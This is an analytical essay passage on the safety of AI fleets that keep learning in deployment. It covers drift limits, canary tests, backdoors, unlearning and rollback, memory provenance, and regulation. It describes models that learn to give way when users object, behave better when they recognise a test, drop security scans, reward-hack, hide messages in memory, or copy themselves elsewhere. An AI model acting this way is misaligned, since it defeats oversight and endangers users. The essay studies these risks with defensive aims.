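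A model can also lose its safety training this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users object when it refuses a request. Most are security professionals or annoyed developers with good reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to comply when someone objects. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes each round of updating as a risk to what earlier rounds established, and cites a benchmark in which training on a sequence of new tasks reduced both safety and general ability.

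Further training can greatly weaken a model's safety training even when the new material is harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) further trained several safety-trained versions of a model on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Direct attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and 20–60% of the time afterwards, depending on the version. Adding 3,000 samples from the original safety training brought the rate back to about 2%.

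That result supports a proposal in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* to give a model a little *character training* each day before redeploying it. This training reinforces the personality and values its developer wants. Jackson and colleagues describe no such step in Composer's cycle. The chemistry experiment is only a partial test of the proposal, since it added the safety samples once, not every day for months. Repeated safety training could also hide a problem. Good examples did not fully remove GPT-4o's context-dependent misalignment, and a standard test might miss what remains.

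Another approach is to limit drift directly. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a recommender that makes small local changes to its weights throughout the hour, then replaces all the weights with those of a central copy so that local drift can't accumulate. But the central copy keeps learning too, and if a bad lesson reached it, each hourly replacement would deliver that lesson again.

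*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests a stricter limit for language models. As the updated model writes, software would measure how far its word probabilities differ from those of the last checkpoint tested before release. If the total difference over a task passed a threshold, the old checkpoint would take over. This would stop a model from behaving very differently for long, but it might not stop a brief departure, such as leaving out one scan command, which changes only a few words in a task that may run to thousands.

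A fixed reference also needs tests that stay useful. If a developer uses the same questions every day, the model may come to do well on those questions in particular. Chan warns about this, especially when test results feed back into learning. The right answers can also change, as when a programming library replaces an old command. Chan suggests checking relationships that should hold whatever the current answer is. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and night, even after the laws change, and a coding assistant should scan a hospital's code as carefully as a bank's. These checks take few resources, but Chan doesn't think they will be enough on their own. When she proposed them in February 2026, researchers had not yet applied them to continual learning.

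### What the early users won't show

Some harm occurs after the test ends. If skipping a code scan leads to a break-in 60 days later, a 39-hour canary test will show only that jobs finish faster. The developer can look for earlier signs, such as the share of releases that include a scan, but only if it already knows that scans matter.

Tests can just as easily miss rare conditions. If a problem appears one day a month, a two-day test has about a 7% chance of catching it. Even a three-month test would have missed Microsoft's dormant fault.

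The formula 3/p doesn't work for a backdoor, because it applies only when the failure happens at a steady rate. If the trigger is rare enough, p is zero until the attacker uses it, and the attacker can wait until the release is complete.

Canary users may also differ from other users. Companies often start with their own staff and with volunteers, who tend to be more skilled than most customers. If the early users of the coding assistant were all software firms with nightly scans, skipping the scan would cause them no trouble. Choosing users at random is better, but the sample may still include too few users from a small group to reveal a problem there. If hospitals made up 2% of uses, the developer would need 50 times as many uses to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% among hospitals alone. That is about 8 million uses, or 82 days at the earlier rate. Enrolling extra hospitals in the canary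 group would be quicker, but hospitals are among the last customers who should test a doubtful update.

A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a learning system could pick up this habit without any plan to deceive. Test questions tend to be formal and systematic, and the model could learn to be more careful with them. Suppose it fails in 1% of real uses, but recognises nine test questions in ten and never fails on those. Its measured failure rate would be 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate.

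Pacchiardi and colleagues also treat this as a risk, warning that a system may change how it explores once it notices that it is in a test environment. Nobody appears to have measured whether repeated testing teaches a deployed model to spot tests, so there is little direct evidence for fleets. A model can also produce the same misleading result without recognising a test. GPT-4o did so after training on partly insecure code, because ordinary test questions were too unlike the coding work where it had gone wrong.

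Canary groups are useful here because their requests come from people doing real work. If a checkpoint fails much more often with canary users than in tests, that gap is a warning. Developers can also keep test sessions out of the training data, which should be fairly easy when all lessons pass through one central process.

### Testing where a system is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing a system at a single moment is the wrong approach if it keeps learning. They want evaluators to study how its behaviour changes as it gains experience. Before release, a developer would let the system learn over many sessions in a simulated environment, where some simulated users would behave normally and others would try to corrupt it. At regular intervals, evaluators would switch off learning and test the system's capabilities and tendencies.

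The developer would then use the records from these runs to train a *predictive monitor*, a separate model that forecasts how the system's behaviour will change, given its current state and the experiences it is about to receive. A good monitor might warn the developer, in time to change the reward, that another week of the current feedback would probably make the assistant drop its safety steps.

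Ordinary monitors might not work as well, because developers tune them on the checkpoint they release. The monitors could raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, or miss failures that did not exist at release.

Forecasting may turn out to be impossible for some systems. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially. If the difference between two copies is d₀ at first and both then have the same experiences, after t updates it is roughly:

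d₀e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is positive in a chaotic system. If each update multiplied the difference by 1.1, it would be about 97 times as large after 48 updates, and a sandbox run would be a poor guide to the real fleet. If each update multiplied it by 0.9, less than 1% of it would remain. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend learning rules that shrink differences in this way, which they call contractive. But such a rule could also erase useful early lessons, since it makes the system's past matter less and less.

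A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into one or another depending on what it experiences. Every sandbox run could end in a harmless pattern even though a rare series of requests would lead to a harmful one. Testing therefore cannot rule out the danger, however many runs go well, although a single bad run would prove that it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this limit, and suggest finding out how common such problems are in today's systems and pausing learning when a monitor's forecasts become unreliable.

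They also think testing after every change is infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. Pooled learning makes this easier in one respect, because a fleet with shared weights has only one current checkpoint to test. But the sandbox would be harder to build, because it would have to imitate the combined feedback of thousands of users, including how they change their requests in response to the model.

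The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that developers set a limit on how far a system can move from its tested state, and evaluate it again if it crosses that limit. The Initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to check a model's internal mechanisms directly. If they knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts, and might see a safeguard weakening before the model's behaviour changed. This is still a research goal, because current methods assume that the model stays the same.

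### What regulators require

American rules for medical devices already cover software that changes after approval. Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety. A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers get permission for planned changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA published guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

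The 2024 text describes a three-part plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks, including those of all the changes combined. The manufacturer should also state whether every device will get the same update and how often devices will be updated. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and doesn't make the change.

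The guidance covers devices that update themselves automatically, but the FDA notes that these are more complex and suggests clear limits on what an automatic update can change. There was little experience with such devices to draw on. When the guidance first became final, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were all "locked", meaning they couldn't learn in use.

The guidance isn't binding, though a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan will probably need new permission. This approach would be hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that a manufacturer can test, such as better accuracy from retraining on more scans of the same type. A developer whose model learns from whatever its users do can't list the lessons in advance. It could commit to a testing procedure and to limits on drift, which would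 be closer to the Oxford proposal.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring, education and medical devices. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in the original assessment. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, a feedback loop in which a model's biases shape its own training data.

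These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A coding assistant would probably fall outside both the American and European rules, even if a hospital ran code that the assistant had failed to scan.

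## Can a bad lesson be contained or taken back?

Suppose a fleet gets new weights every five hours, and one update teaches every copy of the coding assistant to skip the security scan. Nobody notices for ten days. By then the developer has released 48 checkpoints that contain the lesson, along with everything useful the fleet has learned since. The developer could go back to a checkpoint from before that update, retrain without the data that taught the lesson, or train the current model to stop skipping scans.

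Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle for Composer 1.5, and Cursor may no longer work this way. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance*, a thread on the company's forum, someone replying to a customer called the five-hour retraining of Composer 2 a myth and described its checkpoint as static. A developer with a slower cycle would have fewer checkpoints to undo but would face the same choice.

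### Going back to an old checkpoint

Restoring the last good checkpoint is the quickest remedy, but the developer has to work out which one that is. A developer that kept every checkpoint and has a test for skipped scans can test the middle one, rule out half the candidates and repeat. Six tests can find the first bad checkpoint among 48. This search works for a habit that appeared in one update and stayed, but a habit that grew slowly, like Composer's clarifying questions, has no clear starting point.

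Restoring the old checkpoint also throws away ten days of good lessons. For a coding assistant that may be a small loss, since Cursor measured gains of only a few per cent for Composer 1.5. But if the developer had corrected some other fault on the fourth day, going back would bring that fault back.

Before letting the fleet resume learning, the developer must also find out why the fleet learned to skip scans. Otherwise the same reward could lead it to learn the same behavior again within days.

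### Retraining without the tainted data

The developer could use the old checkpoint temporarily while it rebuilds the ten days of lost learning without the sessions that taught the lesson. This requires the other sessions and a record that links each session to an update.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that an exact version of this is possible. Training depends on random choices and on the order of the examples, so training again on the remaining data normally produces a slightly different model. The paper's system logs the order, the random seeds and the size of each training step. To remove some examples, it loads a checkpoint from before their first use and repeats every later step with their contribution set to zero. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate reference run in every weight. Each test used one graphics chip and a fixed set of software,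 so the results don't establish that the method would work for a frontier model trained on thousands of chips. The method also works only if the developer kept such a log from the start.

The number of updates the developer has to repeat depends on when the tainted data went in. If it all went into the 45th update, the developer has to repeat only four. If an attacker's 100 sessions instead arrived at random times over the ten days, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them was in the first update, in which case the developer has to repeat all 48. An older method splits the data into parts and trains a separate piece of the system on each, so that a deletion affects only one piece. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes this method as impractical for a very large model that is already in use.

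Finding all the tainted data may be harder than repeating the training. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails when the developer has identified only some of the poison, because the new model learns the same backdoor from the rest. If an attacker planted 1,000 examples and the developer found 700, the remaining 300 would exceed the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

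When a fleet learns from its own work, deleting the original programmer's session would not remove every example of the mistake. After the first bad update, the assistant skipped scans everywhere, so later sessions contain thousands of new examples. Software can search for sessions with a missing scan command, but it would struggle to find every session in which the assistant had slightly different priorities. Even the sessions left after filtering would be records of what a faulty model did, so a checkpoint rebuilt from them would only approximate what the fleet would have become without the bad lesson.

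If the reward was flawed, there may be no tainted sessions to delete. The developer would then have to rescore all the sessions with a corrected reward before repeating the updates.

### Training the lesson away

The third option is to keep the current checkpoint and train it to run scans again. This might take only one more five-hour cycle, and the fleet would keep most of its good lessons. Cursor appears to have done roughly this when it changed Composer's reward to penalise broken tool calls. However, the model may stop skipping scans only in the situations that the developer tests.

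Research on *machine unlearning*, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, gives reason to worry about whether a bad lesson can be taken back. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers use the term too loosely and should reserve it for methods that produce a model closely matching one retrained without the data. Many methods called unlearning only keep the model from outputting what it learned, and the usual tests often give them good scores for that.

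In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a model recovers material it was made to forget. In a model with 6 billion parameters, one unlearning method lowered accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single round of training on the same material raised it to about 77%. Recovery is easier when the material is taught again, but training on unrelated text also helped the model recover, more slowly. Xu and colleagues found one case in which the forgetting seemed both lasting and limited to its target. When they made many removal requests in a row, models often got much worse at everything, which is a bad sign for a fleet that might need a correction every few weeks.

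Recovery can be even easier than that. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a test in which training on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that one method had removed. The survey also suggests that another common method is easy to reverse because it leaves the model at a point where small changes to the weights can undo the unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which unlearned models produced the forgotten information without further training when someone rephrased the question or translated it into another language.

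In these experiments, researchers gave the model a little extra training to see whether suppressed behavior would return. A fleet that learns on the job gets extra training every five hours anyway. A lesson the developer suppressed on Monday could therefore return by Wednesday, even without an attacker or a new bad example.

However, most of this research concerns facts and dangerous knowledge rather than bad habits. The assistant needs to run a scan reliably by default, but it should still know how to skip one, because the firm with a nightly scan wants it to. Suppressing the habit would be enough if the suppression held in every kind of work. Training on good examples did not achieve that for GPT-4o. Dubiński and colleagues could still bring out its misalignment with coding-like prompts. A developer who tried this remedy would therefore need to test the assistant in settings that closely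 resemble the one where it learned the habit.

Unlearning poisoned data is also unreliable. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on small image classifiers, assuming that the developer had already identified the poisoned images. Success depended heavily on the type of attack, and one method kept the classifier accurate when removing 2,500 images but not when removing 5,000.

### What new weights leave behind

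Even a perfect repair of the weights would leave other traces of those ten days. Some instances may have written "no scan needed" in a shared memory, and an instance running a restored checkpoint would read that note and follow it. So the developer has to roll back the notes too. Lin and colleagues add that a restored memory should leave out anything deleted since the snapshot. Otherwise the rollback would bring back files that a customer had asked the company to erase.

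The developer may also have trained its next model on the fleet's outputs. This is probably how OpenAI's goblins returned in GPT-5.5 after the company had retired their source. The developer would have to search that training data too, including the worked examples with no mention of a scan.

New weights also don't undo work the fleet has already done. At 1,000 unscanned programs a day, customers would now have 10,000 that still need scanning. Lin and colleagues describe a method that restores a whole memory to an earlier date, but its tests exclude effects on the outside world, which must be repaired separately.

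### Deleting a note and its descendants

Deleting a bad note may not remove its contents from memory, because agents write new notes from old ones, as MemoryDojo's derived notes showed. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note with the code. A week later it uses the summary to update her profile. If Alice then asks it to forget her message, the code may survive in the summary, the note and the profile, as well as in backups. Ameur and colleagues also found that the delete function in mem0, a popular memory program, copied the deleted text into a history file.

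Their solution records everything the model could see when it wrote each new note, and encrypts the note with a key that depends on the keys of all those sources. Destroying the key to Alice's message then makes every note that descends from it unreadable, without anyone having to find those notes. In a test with 71 planted secrets, someone who stole the files and the current keys could recover 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each note had its own separate key, and none with the new system.

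The drawback is that the system also deletes many innocent notes. Suppose a note draws on f messages and people delete a random share p of all messages. The note survives only if none of its sources is among them, which has a probability of about:

(1 − p)^f

An agent that summarises whole sessions may have more than 100 messages in view. Deleting 1% of messages then destroyed 73% of its notes. When the agent wrote notes from four messages at a time, the same deletion destroyed only 3.8%. Lin and colleagues found that the score for answering questions from memory fell by half in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Developers can recover much of the loss by having the agent rewrite the missing notes from the remaining sources. Having agents write small notes from few sources reduces this repair work, with or without encryption.

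The method can't help if the same lesson also came from another source, if someone copied the note elsewhere, or if the lesson is already in the weights. A process like dreaming, which reads many sessions before rewriting a memory, would also give each note a very large number of sources.

The closest test for bad lessons is the skill-file experiment in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Lin and colleagues cite. The agent's success rate on computing tasks rose to 62.3% in the third of five rounds, then fell to 50.0%. Deleting the eight skills that had caused trouble recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. Deleting those eight and every skill derived from them recovered 6.7 points, but this required a record of each skill's origins, which real skill libraries usually lack.

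With 50 tasks and three attempts at each, 1.7 points is only two or three attempts. Shang and colleagues go too far in concluding that nothing done afterwards can undo the damage. Restoring a saved copy of the third round's skills should bring back most of the 62.3%, just as restoring an old checkpoint would. Still, the experiment supports keeping both snapshots to roll back to and provenance records, which can limit how far back the rollback has to go.

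A gentler option is to suspend doubtful notes. Lin and colleagues describe a system that links each skill to the sessions that support it. If someone deletes one of those sessions, the system hides the skills that depended on it from agents until someone repairs them.

### Keeping lessons out, or close to home

Shang and colleagues got better results by checking each skill before the agent could use it. A new skill had to be in the right format, pass a language model's review, and not lower the agent's success on 14 other tasks. Software then kept only the skills that worked well together. After five rounds, the agent solved 72% of tasks with 37 skills, while the unfiltered agent had 179 skills. On a separate set of simple commands, the advantage was smaller, 69.0% against 65.5%.

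The trial on other tasks contributed most to that result, but it measured only whether the agent finished the job, so a lesson like "skip the scan" would pass easily. Lessons that affect safety need another check, and human approval is the obvious one. If a fleet proposed 10,000 lessons a day and 1% of them affected safety, reviewers would have 100 to read. The hard part is picking out those 100, because a note recommending "the fast release path" might also lead copies to skip the scan without mentioning it. It would be safer to select lessons by their effect and send a person any lesson that makes copies run a check less often.

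Redwood Research lists further ways to contain a harmful goal that spreads through memory, and most would also work for ordinary mistakes. A company can keep several independent memories, run some instances with no memory, or regularly delete what the fleet has learned. With a reset every 30 days, a lesson added at a random time would last 15 days on average. The resets would also delete good lessons, unless somebody had approved them for keeping.

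Redwood Research expects more protection, with little downside, from measures that leave the fleet's memory alone, such as repeated safety tests during use and a monitor that can't read the shared memory. Such a monitor won't learn from a bad note, though it may misjudge some actions without that context. If the lesson is in the weights, the monitor would also have to run on an older checkpoint.

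Another option is to leave the main model fixed and give each customer a small, removable module of added weights. If one customer's sessions teach a bad lesson, the developer can remove that customer's module without affecting the others. X describes some research systems that keep different data in separate components for this reason. But this separation also means that a hospital's copy, for example, learns nothing from mistakes made at other hospitals.

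Keeping lessons as readable text makes most of these measures easier. Redwood Research warns that text may perform worse than less readable kinds of memory, and that agents might hide messages in it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds the drawback that a misaligned agent could copy its files and start new agents elsewhere far more easily than it could steal a model's weights.

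### Ten pools instead of one

A company could also divide its fleet into pools that learn separately. Suppose it has 100,000 instances, and each update to a pool has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious bad lesson. The table shows what happens over ten days, with 48 updates to every pool.

| Number of pools | Random error in what each pool learns | Instances reached by one bad lesson | Chance of at least one bad lesson | Average number of instances affected |
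|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 5% | about 4,800 |
| 10 | 3.2 times as large | 10,000 | 38% | about 4,800 |
| 100 | 10 times as large | 1,000 | 99% | about 4,800 |

If the fleet is split into ten pools, each pool learns from a tenth of the experience, so its random errors grow by a factor of the square root of ten. A bad lesson reaches a tenth of the fleet, but there are ten times as many updates in which one could appear, so the expected harm stays about the same. Small failures become more common, but a failure of the entire fleet becomes extremely unlikely if the pools' mistakes are independent.

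The extra random error in a smaller pool may not matter much. When 10,000 instances estimated the length of a job, random error shifted their average by about a tenth of a minute. With 1,000 instances, it would shift the average by about a third of a minute, still far less than the two-minute error that all of them shared.

Separate pools also make the ten-day problem easier to solve. If one pool skips scans and nine don't, the difference stands out. The developer can then give the bad pool a healthy pool's current checkpoint instead of rolling it back ten days. But a rare fault that would appear within a day across the whole fleet could take ten days to appear in a single pool.

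The calculation fails if the pools share a cause of error, such as a faulty reward. Pools protect better against one misleading customer, or against an attacker, who would have to poison each pool separately.

### Should a fleet pool its lessons at all?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses hope that companies will not release systems whose weights can drift without limit. In ordinary training, a developer can choose material unlikely to teach bad values, whereas a fleet of copies learns from whatever work its customers provide. The evidence on unlearning gives developers another reason to limit what the weights can learn, because they may not be able to reliably remove a lesson later.

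That hope depends on systems with limited updates being good enough for most paid work. The essay considers this plausible, but it also quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing whole new fields would require constant changes to the weights and doubts that language models could do it at all. Competitors would also have to hold back, including those who publish their models openly. And a limit on public releases would not cover agents inside the companies, such as the ones in OpenAI's own training runs and tests that broke into Hugging Face.

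The opposing argument is that pooling helps safety, because a developer can see faults from the whole fleet in one place and send one correction to every copy. Jackson and colleagues make part of this argument by describing each attempted reward hack as a bug report. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also lists quick correction as a possible benefit. If an agent misbehaves in a new situation, its developer could retrain it promptly, which might work better than the usual fix of adding a line to its instructions. But the essay leaves open whether methods that teach skills well will teach values equally well.

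This argument holds only if somebody notices the fault and the correction removes it before much harm is done. Broken tool calls met those conditions fairly well, but a skipped scan might go unnoticed for months.

The argument for pooled learning is also stronger when it is compared with copies that learn separately, each of which would need its own correction, than with copies that don't learn at all. The developer of a frozen model can already collect complaints from all users and send them a corrected version. Pooled learning mainly makes corrections spread faster, and it spreads bad lessons just as fast.

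The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because one concerns how far a system can drift and the other concerns how widely it shares what it learns. A fleet could share approved notes with every copy while keeping its weights close to a tested checkpoint. Whether companies would accept these limits depends largely on how much better an unrestricted fleet would perform, and nobody has published that comparison.
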